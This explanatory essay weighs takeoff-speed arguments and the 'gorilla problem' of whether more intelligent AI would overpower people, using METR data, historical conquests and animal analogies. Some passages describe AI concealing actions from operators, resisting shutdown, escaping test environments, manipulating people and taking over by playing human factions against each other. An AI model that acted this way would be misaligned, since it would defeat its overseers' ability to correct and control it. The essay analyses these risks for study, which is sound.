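Christiano points out that natural selection did little to make chimpanzees better at technology, science or accumulating culture, because it favoured whatever helped them survive and reproduce in their surroundings. Simple changes could have made them much better at technology, but those changes didn't spread because they weren't what helped a chimpanzee have more offspring. Selection also doesn't favour a trait because it will help distant descendants, and people who pass on knowledge may gain little from it even when their group gains a lot. Once circumstances changed and these abilities did help our ancestors reproduce,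 the abilities could improve quickly, which would have looked like a jump to someone watching only technology.

Christiano says chimpanzees are nearly useless "because they aren't optimized to be useful". AI developers, in contrast, try to make their systems useful all along, so he expects usefulness to improve much more steadily than human power did.

He also argues that the human case can be only limited evidence about intelligence in general. Suppose that, before thinking about human history, someone gives his explanation a 50% chance of being true. A jump in human power is then at least 50% likely if intelligence improves smoothly, and at most 100% likely if intelligence tends to jump. Learning that the jump in human power happened can therefore at most double the odds that intelligence tends to jump. Someone who started with a 25% chance should end up with at most 40%.

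The steady progress Christiano expects is still very fast. He predicts that the world economy will double over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Doubling in four years means growing by 19% a year, about six times as fast as today. Yudkowsky instead expects growth to stay near its usual rate until a superintelligence abruptly ends it.

In a written exchange (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021), Yudkowsky replied to Christiano that chimpanzees are nearly useless because their intelligence isn't general. Building a nuclear power station takes physics, chemistry, metallurgy and much else, and no animal could have evolved a separate talent for each. Humans evolved brains for chipping hand axes, carrying water and outwitting each other, and those same brains turned out to be capable of physics, chemistry and the rest. Few genetic changes separate us from chimpanzees, so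 a small change in design must have improved minds in many fields at once. Developers might come across a similar change in AI.

This is a good answer to part of Christiano's argument. Christiano can explain why selection took so long to produce such a change, but that doesn't explain why the change had such broad effects. But Yudkowsky concedes that progress should look somewhat different when developers are aiming for generality. He also accepts that GPT-3's training, which produced broad but shallow abilities, followed a path somewhat more like the one Christiano expects.

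Yudkowsky also rejects the idea that an AI with 95% of the necessary technology should have at least 10% of the impact. He says chimpanzees have most of what is in a human brain, but none can drive a car with even ten times the human accident rate. He also asks which earlier company had 95% of Jeff Bezos's ideas and is now worth a tenth as much as Amazon. The business example is weaker because customers go to whichever shop is best. A shop almost as good as Amazon can still lose nearly all of them, so a big difference in market value doesn't prove a big difference in ability.

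Concealment is a better example. An AI that could hide 95% of what it was doing would still expect its operators to catch it, and might behave well for that reason. If it became able to hide everything, it would lose that reason, so a small improvement in its ability to hide could change its behaviour abruptly.

### Would developers overlook what evolution overlooked?

A year before that exchange, Ngo had divided Christiano's argument into two questions in *Continuing the takeoffs debate* (2020). The first was whether simple changes to chimpanzees or other animals would make them much better at accumulating culture, which he gave a 50% chance. The second was whether people will continually pursue every simple but powerful change to their AIs, which he gave 30%. As Ngo understands it, Christiano's argument works only if both answers are yes, and the chance of that would be 15% if the two were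 independent. But Ngo moved only slightly towards expecting a very fast takeoff, since these were rough guesses about a small part of the subject. Rejecting one argument against a jump also doesn't prove that there will be one.

Ngo considers three explanations for why other animals have so little culture. He gives a 40% chance that the main reason is that language and teaching aren't much use to an animal without better reasoning and social skills. This fits Lewis and Laland's finding that small improvements in copying can make a skill last much longer. He gives a 45% chance that culture would have been useful but selection didn't favour it, perhaps because speakers could deceive their listeners or get nothing in return for honest information. He gives a 15% chance that advanced cultural skills were too complex for other animals to evolve. Only the second explanation supports Christiano.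 If the first or third is right, an ability can suddenly become valuable or attainable once other abilities are in place, and the same could happen in AI.

Ngo was more pessimistic about the second question because whole fields can overlook good ideas. Many AI researchers gave up on neural networks after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert criticised an early version in their 1969 book *Perceptrons*. If computing power keeps growing while researchers miss an important idea, the idea may have a much larger effect when someone finds it. Developers may also be unable to specify exactly what they want, so they might train AIs on tasks that are easy to score and hope the skills carry over to everything else. Other abilities could then improve as suddenly as human abilities did.

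The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah objected that the answer to the first question is obviously yes, because otherwise humans couldn't have evolved. He thinks what matters is what each process selects for, not how clever it is. Even developers as blind as natural selection would make steady progress in usefulness if they always kept the most useful systems. He compares the human case to a physicist who takes up abstract algebra because a problem requires it. Her years of physics make algebra easy to learn, so her ability in it jumps, but nobody would conclude that her ability in physics had jumped too.

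Ngo clarified his question with a thought experiment in which someone breeds monkeys, always choosing those that seem to be making the most progress towards a technological civilisation. Shah thought the monkeys would progress much more steadily than our ancestors did, while Ngo leaned slightly towards thinking they would not. Nobody can settle this by experiment, because even the more modest breeding programme Ngo had in mind, which aimed only for the beginnings of culture, would take up to 100,000 years.

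Shah is probably right that the goal of selection matters more than the selector's skill. But that makes Ngo's worry about easily scored tasks more important. If developers are really selecting for good benchmark scores, AI's usefulness outside the benchmarks can lag for years and then improve quickly, as technology did in human evolution.

### Did passing on knowledge cause the jump?

Hanson had already given a cultural explanation in 2008, when he debated Yudkowsky on the blog they shared. He credited human success largely to people's ability to share innovations. He expected AI developers to keep copying and trading with each other, so that no single AI would suddenly get far ahead of the rest of the world.

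Hanson expects growth to speed up. By his estimates, the human economy doubled roughly every 250,000 years among foragers, every 1,000 years among farmers and every 15 years after the industrial revolution, so growth accelerated about 250-fold and then 67-fold. Another acceleration of that size would cut the doubling time to between three weeks and three months, but the whole economy would still be growing together. Ngo would like researchers to compare this view with those of Yudkowsky and Christiano, who both expect much faster change than most people do.

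Quintin Pope gives a more detailed cultural explanation in *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* (2023). He argues that in most species, nearly everything an animal learns is lost when it dies, and only its genes carry information to the next generation. He assumes that a brain updates itself twice a second, or about 1.2 billion times in a 20-year generation, while genes get one round of selection. Even if only one ten-thousandth of what people learn ends up in their culture, culture would accumulate information about 100,000 times as fast as genes do. These inputs are guesses, but if the true share were a thousand times smaller, culture would still be more than 100 times as fast.

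On this account, human power jumped because our ancestors stopped wasting so much learning. AI developers have never wasted it on that scale. They put most of their computing power into a few large models, which learn from human culture from the start, rather than training billions of small models and deleting each one soon afterwards. Developers do usually train each new model from scratch, but if each model uses ten times as much computation as the last, reusing all the computation spent on earlier ones would add only about 11%.

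Pope concludes that human evolution gives us no reason to expect a sudden jump in AI ability. He compares drawing lessons from it to a carmaker fearing that its cars will explode because another company once used landmines as hubcaps. He thinks a fast takeoff could still happen if AIs take over AI research or gather their own training data, but he expects either to cause a less abrupt change than culture did in humans.

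*Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* calls it quite a leap to ignore evolution altogether. If we ignored every past case whose cause we understood and couldn't find in AI, we would have to throw out most of the cases people use to make forecasts. That objection is fair, but if Pope has found the main cause of the human jump, and AI lacks it, the jump should count for very little as evidence about AI.

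The AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit doubts that Pope has found it. Animals have many ways to pass on what they learn, and young ones can copy their parents. In some parts of a monkey's brain, about 10% of neurons respond similarly when the monkey does something and when it sees another monkey do it. If passing on more knowledge would have been so valuable, Kulveit finds it suspicious that selection didn't make more use of the means animals already had.

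He suggests that the important event may have been when ideas began to spread and evolve by themselves. That could depend on finding the right idea rather than on how much an animal can teach. He imagines a world in which anyone who repeats an exact 128-bit message can cast a powerful spell. Apes might have been able to learn and repeat it for millions of years, but nothing would change until one of them happened to find it. Such a breakthrough could be very sudden, and could in principle happen among AIs.

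A commenter replied to Kulveit that animals' ways of passing on information are far weaker than speech and don't let each generation improve on what the last one learned. Much of Pope's explanation therefore still holds, and the reply fits the evidence that chimpanzees can learn from each other but barely build on what they learn. But the reply doesn't explain what started human culture, so Kulveit is right that nobody can confidently rule out something similar in AI.

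Kulveit also thinks AI still wastes a lot of learning. He gives the example of a user who explains something new to GPT-4 and then opens a new chat, where the model can't use the explanation. This resembles the waste Pope finds in animals. If millions of copies of a model each learn something while working and then lose it, developers might get a large one-off gain by finding a good way to combine and keep those lessons. Pope's calculation about reusing old training runs doesn't cover this possibility.

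### A jump from a new kind of AI

The researcher Steven Byrnes expects a jump for a different reason. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he argues that large language models, the kind of AI behind Claude and GPT, will never become superintelligent. He expects someone to discover a much more powerful way for machines to learn, based on a fairly simple idea.

His main evidence is the human cortex, which he thinks is more or less a single learning method repeated across about 100 million similar units, each with roughly six layers. The instructions for building it have to fit into our genome, and there wasn't much evolution between our common ancestor with chimpanzees and us. Yet people with this same brain design went on to invent farming, computers and rockets. A person can learn to operate a new kind of robot by remote control with a few hours of practice, without needing a redesigned brain.

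Byrnes guesses that developers could train an AI of this kind on a single graphics chip made for video games. He thinks that once it began to look impressive, 30 person-years of work or less might be enough to make it superintelligent. He contrasts this with the forecast *AI 2027*, which allows millions of person-years for the same progress. If Byrnes is right, we can't learn much about takeoff from the progress of language models, because a different kind of AI could overtake them with little warning.

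The cortex is good evidence that there are better ways to learn than the ones developers use now, since people learn to speak and reason from far less text than a language model needs. It is much weaker evidence that the rest would take only a few years of work. People needed accumulated knowledge as well as a human brain to invent rockets. People with much the same brain foraged for nearly 290,000 years before anyone farmed, and each engineer today spends decades learning what others have worked out.

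Critics also ask why nobody has found this method already, given how much money it would make. Byrnes concedes that very profitable technologies rarely depend on a simple idea that everyone missed for years, but he gives some examples, such as wheeled suitcases. He adds that a million-dollar prize hadn't led anyone to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Claude, a language model, has since done much of the work of proving it. That makes it harder to believe that language models are close to their limits, though Byrnes had set them a different test, founding a company and growing it to a billion dollars in yearly revenue without human help.

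### How fast AI has improved so far

AI progress can look steady or sudden depending on what we measure. AlphaGo's victory over Lee Sedol in 2016 came as a shock, but Yudkowsky and Soares note that researchers could later draw a graph showing that the methods behind it had improved gradually.

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, times skilled people on a range of tasks, mostly in software, and finds the task length, in human working time, at which a model succeeds half the time. That length has grown roughly exponentially for several years, and METR reported in 2025 that it had been doubling about every seven months. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports a length of 4 hours and 49 minutes for that model at the end of 2025. METR warned that it had too little data on long tasks to be precise.

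The same model could manage only 27-minute tasks if it had to succeed 80% of the time, no better than older models. The two figures differ by a factor of nearly 11, or about two years of progress if task length doubles every seven months. An employer who can check the work and discard failures may therefore find AI useful long before one who needs it to be right nearly every time.

In November 2026, METR published an assessment of progress inside Anthropic after studying the company's internal data for about 11 weeks. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, benchmark scores had been rising since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the speedup.

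Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributes about 80% of the acceleration in Anthropic's progress to the use of AI in research, though with a lot of uncertainty. If that is right, progress without AI's help would have been only about 1.2 times as fast as before. Using AI to speed up AI research is an early form of the feedback loop that both Pope and Yudkowsky think could cause a fast takeoff.

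Anthropic's staff estimated in informal polls that the newest model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence. Even if they were accurate, they wouldn't conflict with the lower figure for the whole company. If AI made people 12 times as fast at half of their work and no faster at the other half, they would be only 1.8 times as fast overall.

METR's estimate has other weaknesses. The benchmarks use tasks that are easy to check, so they may exaggerate the real improvement, which is the problem Ngo worried about. Progress may also have been unusually slow in the earlier period, which would make the recent pace look faster. METR therefore gives a wider range of 1.3 to 3 times for the overall acceleration. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most useful from the public version, and Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly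 accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* mentions some disagreement within METR's team. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said it was hard to tell exactly how much.

It can be surprisingly hard to tell a jump from an acceleration, even with good data. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), says that people who looked only at Anthropic's public models could argue that ability stepped up once, with the Mythos model, and that the pace otherwise didn't change. The unreleased models that METR included make that explanation much less plausible, because they kept improving at the faster rate.

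So far, this looks nothing like the step from ape to human, but it could still lead to very fast change. If progress stayed at twice its old pace, the next three years would bring what used to take six. If the pace doubled every year, they would bring what used to take 28 (4 + 8 + 16). METR saw no sign of an obstacle that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but it had changed its mind about possible obstacles several times and wasn't confident. A single doubling isn't enough evidence to tell which path AI is on.

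Some benchmark scores have risen much more abruptly. In March 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation launched ARC-AGI-3, a set of game-like puzzles whose rules players have to work out. People could solve all the puzzles, while the best AI models at the time scored under 1%. In November, the foundation verified a score of 100% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. That run used a setup adapted to OpenAI's models. The model scored 70.3% with the standard setup, so part of the improvement came from the software around the model.

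A rise like this can come from steady improvement in something more basic. Suppose a puzzle takes ten steps and a player has to get all of them right.

| Chance of getting each step right | Chance of solving the puzzle |
|---|---|
| 60% | 0.6% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

On puzzles that take ten correct steps, an AI that improved from 60% to 80% accuracy per step would still fail nearly nine times in ten, and might seem to have made little progress. Going from 80% to 99% is a slightly smaller improvement per step, but it would take the AI from solving one puzzle in nine to solving nine in ten. This threshold matters in practice, since few people would use a system that finishes 0.6% of its tasks. But it comes from the number of steps in the task, and doesn't require a sudden change in the AI. Someone who measured only finished puzzles would be surprised by the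 jump, but could have anticipated it by measuring accuracy on single steps.

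## Does the more intelligent side usually prevail?

A gradual takeoff would not by itself keep people in control of AI. If the more intelligent side usually gets its way, people would still lose control, but more slowly. Russell's gorilla problem is the best-known argument for expecting the more intelligent side to prevail.

### From gorillas to people

Transpolitica's *The Control Problem* reproduces the passage of *Human Compatible* in which Russell names the problem. He writes that about ten million years ago, the ancestors of gorillas accidentally started the lineage that led to humans. He thinks gorillas would view this very negatively if they could tell us, because their species has no future beyond what we allow. He wants people to avoid ending up in the same position with superintelligent machines.

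Russell (2022) argues in *If We Succeed* that our intelligence gives us power over other species, and that we will build systems with superhuman intelligence, so we will have to keep power forever over things more powerful than ourselves. He defines power as the ability to achieve one's objectives regardless of what others want or do. This is stricter than defining it as the ability to change the world to suit one's aims, because it requires being able to get one's way against opposition.

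Each step of the argument needs its own premise:

| Step | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| Gorillas' survival depends on human choices | People can destroy or protect gorillas and their forests, and gorillas can't stop them |
| Humans have this power because they are more intelligent | Intelligence made the difference, not something else that humans have |
| Machines will be more intelligent than humans | AI can far exceed us in the abilities that mattered |
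| Machines will have power over humans | What happened between humans and gorillas would happen again between machines and humans |
| Our survival will depend on the machines' choices | The machines will act on aims that we can't correct |

The first step is true. For the last, Russell argues that people will give machines fixed objectives and leave out something important. A machine that pursued the wrong objective very competently could cause a disaster without consciousness or malice. It would also resist being switched off, because it couldn't achieve its objective afterwards. In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, Russell says we could no more "just switch it off" than beat AlphaGo by putting stones on the right squares. But a game of Go starts with an empty board, whereas people would start this contest owning the computers and the power stations.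 As in Nakamura's games against Leela, the result would depend on the size of the weaker player's head start.

Russell also thinks we might not see defeat coming. He told NDTV (*On Risk From Superintelligence, Top AI Expert's Chimpanzee-Nukes Analogy*) that chimpanzees can't understand how humans could make them extinct because they can't comprehend nuclear weapons. That is true, but the actual threats to chimpanzees are hunting and the loss of their forest, which shows that a species can lose to much more ordinary methods than the ones it can't imagine.

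The second and fourth premises are claims about what intelligence does in general, so we can test them on other cases.

### Leopards, gnats and rats

*Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* objects that humans and chimpanzees are only a single example. Chimpanzees are presumably cleverer than the leopards they live alongside, but leopards sometimes kill them, and chimpanzees don't reshape the forest for their own purposes. Its author, who is not a zoologist, knows of no general pattern in which the cleverest animal in an area rules it or wipes out the animals that threaten it. Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts makes the same point in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), writing that elephants don't rule gnats and don't obviously control their environment any more than gnats do.

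Humans don't prevail over every less intelligent species. Mosquitoes still spread malaria, which kills hundreds of thousands of people a year, and no city has got rid of its rats. Rats are less intelligent than gorillas but have done far better in a world run by people, because they breed quickly and eat almost anything. How a species fares under human power seems to depend more on traits like these than on how close its intelligence is to ours.

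The best reply is that intelligence becomes decisive only above a threshold, and only humans have crossed it. Below it, claws, size and rapid breeding matter more. Commenters on the essay suggest that the threshold might be the ability to make weapons better than any animal's natural ones, for which a bow and arrow might be enough. They also suggest the ability to build shelter and store food, or to cooperate in groups too large for any one person to know everyone.

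A threshold would explain why leopards still kill chimpanzees, but it would also make the gorilla problem harder to establish. Machines would have to cross a second threshold, not just be more intelligent than we are, and humans are still the only evidence that such thresholds exist. The essay says there could be one but that there is no reason to be 90% confident of it.

Another commenter objects that people who expect the cleverer side to win are thinking of chess and Go, where one player's gain is always the other's loss. Real conflicts often leave both sides worse off. In 1973, John Maynard Smith and George Price modelled this with a game in which two animals want the same food. "Hawks" fight for it and "doves" back down. A hawk takes everything from a dove, two doves get half each on average, and two hawks fight until one is injured. If the food adds V to an animal's fitness and an injury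 subtracts C, and C is larger than V, natural selection leads to a population in which a fraction V/C are hawks. If V is 2 and C is 10, a fifth of the animals are hawks, and only 4% of meetings lead to a fight.

In the game of chicken, two drivers head toward each other, each hoping the other will swerve. A driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel beats any opponent who would rather swerve than crash, however clever the opponent is. So a less intelligent side can sometimes protect itself with a threat it can't take back. But that side has to be able to do real damage, which gorillas can't. A superintelligence might also disarm the threat first, or make so many copies of itself that losing some would hardly matter.

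### What happened to the Neanderthals

If a fair test can include only species above the human threshold, the closest case is the disappearance of the Neanderthals. They lived in Europe and western Asia for hundreds of thousands of years, used fire, hunted large animals and had brains about as big as ours. They died out roughly 40,000 years ago, several thousand years after modern humans began to settle in Europe. Neanderthals and modern humans also had children together, which is why most people whose ancestors lived outside Africa get about 2% of their DNA from Neanderthals.

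Nobody knows whether Neanderthals were less intelligent than modern humans. Their skulls were a different shape, and a few genes that affect brain development differ between them and us, but researchers can't tell from these differences how well Neanderthals could reason or speak. Modern humans may instead have prevailed because they had larger and better-connected groups, as Henrich's model would suggest, or better clothing and weapons. Neanderthal DNA shows that their groups were small and that some individuals had closely related parents, so they may have been vulnerable to bad luck and changes in climate.

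Modern humans didn't need a big advantage to replace Neanderthals. If a population of 10,000 Neanderthals shrank by 2% each generation, fewer than 100 would be left after about 230 generations, or a little under 6,000 years. A slightly lower birth rate could cause that decline without any war.

Modern humans also didn't always prevail. Some had reached the Near East more than 100,000 years ago but did not last there, and Neanderthals later lived in the same region. If intelligence had decided the outcome, modern humans should probably have prevailed then, as they did later, unless human minds changed in between.

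### Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso

Contests between groups of modern humans are much better documented. In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (2020), Daniel Kokotajlo uses three of them to argue that a small force with modest advantages can take over a large part of the world. Kokotajlo is not a historian, and he later led the forecast *AI 2027*.

| | Cortés in Mexico | Pizarro in Peru | Afonso in the Indian Ocean |
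|---|---|---|---|
| Europeans | About 500 at the landing in 1519 | 168 in 1532 | Usually about 1,000 |
| Advantage in weapons | Steel armour, horses and guns, all new to the Aztecs | The same, all new to the Incas | Somewhat better ships, armour and cannon, though some enemies had more guns |
| Local allies | 80,000 to 200,000 in the final assault | Some Inca generals and their followers | Local rivals of his enemies |
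| Epidemic | Smallpox, from 1520 | A plague before he arrived | None |

Cortés entered Tenochtitlan, a city of over 200,000 people, as a guest and took the Aztec emperor hostage. The inhabitants later drove him out, inflicting heavy losses. He returned in 1521 with about 1,000 Spaniards and an army of people who resented Aztec rule, and took the city. Pizarro promised the Inca emperor that he came in peace, ambushed him, and gave orders through him for months. The Portuguese commander Afonso de Albuquerque seized ports that controlled much of the trade across the Indian Ocean.

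Spaniards made up only about 1% of Cortés's army in the final assault, so calling it a small force is misleading. The Tlaxcalans, who supplied many of the warriors, had their own reasons to fight the Aztecs and could have seen the war as their own, fought with Spanish help. Much of the early testimony comes from the Spanish, and Gardiner, in *The Aztec Empire*, warns that they presented their exploitation as a just war. Kokotajlo treats the alliances as part of Spanish skill. He suggests that an AI might likewise gain power by advising one group of people against another, without having to fight humanity with robots.

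A commenter, citing the historian Alfred Crosby and the geographer Jared Diamond, argues that disease was the main cause of the conquests and that technology and strategy mattered relatively little. Europeans could not conquer most of Africa until the late 19th century, when they had quinine to treat malaria. Kokotajlo at first cautioned that such takeovers might need "times of chaos & disruption", but withdrew this caveat after reading three history books. He says in *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors* that the books did not change his overall opinion.

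Disease mattered more in Peru than he allows. It killed the Inca emperor and set off the civil war that Pizarro exploited. In Mexico, Cortés took the emperor hostage in 1519, before smallpox arrived, though the disease did weaken the city before the final siege. Afonso won without any epidemic, but he was capturing ports, not empires, and he failed to take Aden in 1513.

Weapons were not enough either. Kokotajlo doubts that 500 local warriors with Cortés's equipment and training could have conquered Mexico. He thinks the conquerors' other advantage was cunning, which came from experience. The Spanish had already conquered the Canary Islands, and Pizarro could copy Cortés, while the Incas had never met anyone who behaved like the Spanish.

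There is no evidence of any difference in innate intelligence between the Spanish and the people they conquered. The conquests therefore support the idea that one side can lose control of its future very quickly, even when the other is not innately more intelligent. Kokotajlo suggests that greater intelligence could give an AI the kind of advantage that experience gave Pizarro, which may be true, but we can't conclude it from the conquests.

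Kokotajlo also says he didn't pick only the successes, because the Aztec and Inca empires were the two largest in the Americas. But large empires may have been unusually easy to take over, since whoever held the emperor could give orders to everyone else. The Mapuche of southern Chile, who had no emperor to capture, drove the Spanish out of most of their land around 1600 and stayed independent until the 1880s.

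### Alice, Bob and a billion agents

The conquests fit Grace's first objection, that human success doesn't come from individual intelligence. She imagines Alice, a Stone Age genius who might struggle all day to fetch a pot of water, and Bob, an ordinary American today who can order drinks from across the oceans. Bob can do this because of what other people have worked out, and because things like banks and telephones help millions of strangers cooperate.

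A machine as clever as one person would therefore gain very little from cleverness alone. Even a machine twice as clever as anyone alive would get only a larger share of the technology everyone uses, not technology twice as good. Grace points out that the Manhattan Project took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with the brilliant mathematician John von Neumann among them. She concedes that AI would probably be better than people at absorbing recorded knowledge and at coordinating. But it might not be allowed to own property or hold office, and if its owners kept its earnings, it wouldn't grow more powerful by working.

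The strongest reply is that superintelligence could take the form of many machines rather than one. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, expects there could soon be billions of AI agents, better than the best humans at almost everything and much faster. Even one billion would be ten thousand times the workforce of the Manhattan Project. They would be more like a society than like Alice, though they would still need factories and raw materials.

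Grace gives another reply in a footnote. If the hardest problem any mathematician can solve is at level 9, a society of mathematicians can't solve a level 10 problem either. The first AI to solve one would be only slightly better than the best human, yet ahead of all of humanity. Proving the Riemann hypothesis and proving the Unique Games Conjecture are close to being such problems. In fields where the best mind matters more than the total amount of work, a single mind can outperform a whole society.

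AI may also get into systems without permission. *Godfather of AI* (Egan, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in July that models had escaped their test environments and hacked into other systems, and that Meta soon disclosed a similar case. These incidents were far from a takeover, but they show that denying an AI access doesn't always keep it out.

Grace's second objection is that intelligence may not be an overwhelming advantage. Money, allies and a reputation for honesty help too. She cites estimates that people with an IQ of 130 earn only about $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average intelligence. Elected politicians are only slightly cleverer than their voters, and Mensa, the society for people with high IQs, "isn't a major force in the world".

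These comparisons are weaker than they look. Clever people don't form a team with shared goals, and they compete mostly with each other for the best jobs. They also have ordinary lifespans and can't copy themselves. But that means some of an AI's advantages over clever people, such as speed and numbers, would be separate from its intelligence, which is close to Grace's point.

She also asks why the more intelligent side should eventually beat one that starts with more resources. Suppose David starts with 100 times as much wealth as Charlotte, and his wealth grows by 3% a year. If Charlotte's intelligence lets her wealth grow by 10% a year, she catches up in 70 years. If hers grows by only 4%, she needs nearly 480 years, and David has plenty of time to notice and stop her. So a small advantage can eventually overcome a large head start, but only if it persists and the other side doesn't stop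 it.

Finally, Grace argues that the usual case for AI risk would also predict that corporations will take over the world. They pursue goals that differ from ours and can do far more than any individual, yet people mostly keep them under control. But corporations depend on employees who can refuse or report an order, and a company made up of AI agents might not.

Grace concludes that AI could be an existential danger but sees no reason to think this overwhelmingly likely. Her objections work well against the argument that greater intelligence alone would give AI control, but less well against a forecast like Christiano's, in which AIs are also numerous, fast and able to coordinate.

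### The baby and its mother

Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, told a conference in August 2025 that a baby and its mother are our only example of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one (Futurism, *Mommy Issues*). In ABC Color's *¿Y si el futuro de la IA es ser como una madre* (2026), he explained that a baby can control what its mother does by crying because her instinct makes her respond.

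Hinton expects any capable AI agent to try to stay alive and gain more control, so he wants developers to give AI something like a maternal instinct. He thinks even an AI able to rewrite its own code would keep this instinct. A mother may wish she could sleep when her baby cries, but she wouldn't want to lose the instinct that wakes her, because she knows the baby would suffer.

This is a good reason to think that caring could last, if developers could create it. Playtech.ro's *„Nașul inteligenței artificiale” spune că relația omenirii cu AI-ul superinteligent va semăna* reports that Hinton doesn't know how they would do that. It also reports another of his comparisons, in which a superintelligence could manipulate us as easily as an adult bribes a three-year-old with sweets. The adult is in charge in both comparisons, and only the adult's motives differ.

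A baby therefore doesn't have power in Russell's sense. Its mother gives it what it needs because she wants to, and she still decides where it lives and what it eats. Natural selection favoured this desire to provide because children carry their parents' genes, but an AI would not share our genes.

Like babies, some parasites can influence more intelligent animals by triggering particular behaviours. A cuckoo chick gets reed warblers to feed it, although they gain nothing by it, and the rabies virus, which has no brain, can make a dog bite. But these abilities evolved over a very long time, and some birds have learned to throw out cuckoo eggs.

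The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li rejects Hinton's proposal. She says people should never give up their dignity, and she wants AI that protects human autonomy. Emmett Shear, who briefly led OpenAI, would rather build cooperative relationships between people and AI. A well-cared-for baby is safe but has no say in how the household is run, and both Li and Shear want more than that for people.

### Ants with human servants

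In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, Conitzer suggests that people might not keep control of their future even if a superintelligence sincerely tried to do what they wanted. He imagines that ants have somehow made humans want to serve them, and writes seven short memoirs in the voices of such humans.

In the first case, humans build bridges for the ants and spear anteaters. They never study disease, because ants couldn't ask them to, so they can only watch when colonies start to die. In the second, humans have more freedom and get satisfaction from killing anteaters, so they breed anteaters and release them next to the colonies to have more to kill. The ants can't object, because they have no concept of an anteater farm.

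In later memoirs, humans follow different rules. In one, they understand the fungus that is killing the ants but can only give advice, which the ants can't follow. In another, humans can take only actions that ants would recognise, so they lead infected ants away but can't use a fungicide. In the last, a council of humans tries to work out what ants would want if they understood physics, and sends some ants away in spaceships at close to the speed of light.

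Conitzer's dilemma is that if the ants limit humans to what ants can understand, they lose most of the benefit, and if they don't, humans make the important decisions for them. He acknowledges that the analogy is strained because we would create AI ourselves, whereas ants couldn't have brought any of this about. But he is using it to ask what success would look like, not how anyone would achieve it.

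The thought experiment depends on how wide the gap is. Ants can't understand disease at all, while people can follow an explanation, ask questions and learn new concepts. If Deutsch is right that nothing is in principle beyond human explanation, we would never be quite in the ants' position, though we might not have time to understand each decision. Conitzer doubts we can be confident of this, and points out that people still have little intuitive grasp of quantum physics after a century of studying it. He also thinks AI could be dangerous well before the gap gets that wide, for instance by designing a deadly organism while remaining worse than us at other things.

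### Losing influence, losing habitat and dying out

"Losing control" could mean several very different outcomes, and each requires something different from the machines.

People could lose influence without any contest. In NDTV's *Can AI Destroy Humanity?*, Russell describes a slow process in which office workers teach AI to do their jobs, and companies, governments and universities let it run things. As people do less mental work, their abilities weaken and they depend on AI even more. This could happen even if the machines don't want power, as long as people keep finding it easier to let them decide. The babies in Hinton's comparison and the ants in Conitzer's have little influence, but they might live comfortably.

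Habitat loss requires a conflict over resources but not hostility. Farmers who clear a forest usually have nothing against the chimpanzees in it. Machines need land, minerals and energy, and this could conflict with people's need for farmland, clean water and a fairly narrow range of temperatures. How much people lost would depend on how far the machines expanded and whether anything stopped them.

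Extinction is the hardest outcome to infer from the fate of other apes, because the other great apes are still alive. Humans breed slowly, which makes a species vulnerable, but there are billions of us, spread over every continent. Most species that people have wiped out were much rarer or lived in much smaller areas. People have tried to eradicate some widespread diseases, but so far have succeeded only with smallpox and the cattle disease rinderpest. An AI that was merely indifferent to us might therefore leave survivors, unless it changed the whole planet. In Russell's faster scenario, machines see people as a threat and set out to kill them all.

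Experts usually give probabilities only for extinction. Hinton has put the chance of extinction within 30 years at 10% to 20%, and according to BetaKit's *AI godfather Geoffrey Hinton says we must convince AI that it’s our*, he now "optimistically" thinks it is below 15%. Someone could accept that figure and still think people are much more likely to lose most of their influence than to go extinct.

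Mountain gorillas have lost influence and much of their habitat, but they have not died out. Their population has grown from a few hundred in the 1980s to more than 1,000 today because people guard them from poachers and send vets to treat their injuries. This protection depends on people wanting gorillas to survive, which the gorillas could do nothing to bring about.

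## Will AI extend human power or become a rival to it?

In the gorilla problem, AI is a separate party with its own aims, as humans are to gorillas. Narayanan and Kapoor reject that picture in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, arguing that AI can remain a tool that makes its users more powerful.

### AI as the next tool

Narayanan and Kapoor start with power because people fear what AI might do to the world. They argue that technology has already made people "superintelligent" compared with ancestors who had much the same bodies and brains, and that people can adopt AI as they adopted earlier technologies. They conclude that it isn't useful to call an AI more intelligent than a person who has its help, since human intelligence includes the ability to use tools and to absorb other intelligences.

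History supports most of this argument. But its reassuring conclusion depends on people keeping control of a tool that can act by itself. The history of spears and steam engines is very little evidence about whether they would, because a spear can't hunt without its owner.

Narayanan and Kapoor defend that premise separately. They describe the danger as a chain in which growing capabilities give AI systems more power, and that power leads to a loss of human control. We could break the chain by keeping capable systems from gaining power, or by making sure that powerful systems act in our interests. People who worry about superintelligence are mostly pessimistic about the first option and work on the second, while Narayanan and Kapoor take the opposite view.

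They don't want a person to approve every action. That would remove most of the benefit of automation, so either the person would start approving actions without checking them or the business would lose to a less careful competitor. They prefer methods engineers already use elsewhere. Operators can give an AI access only to what its task requires, install circuit breakers that stop it when it passes a set limit, and use a simpler, more reliable AI to monitor a more capable one. They predict that supervising AI and specifying what it should do will make up a growing share of human work, much as factory workers went from making things by hand to overseeing machines.

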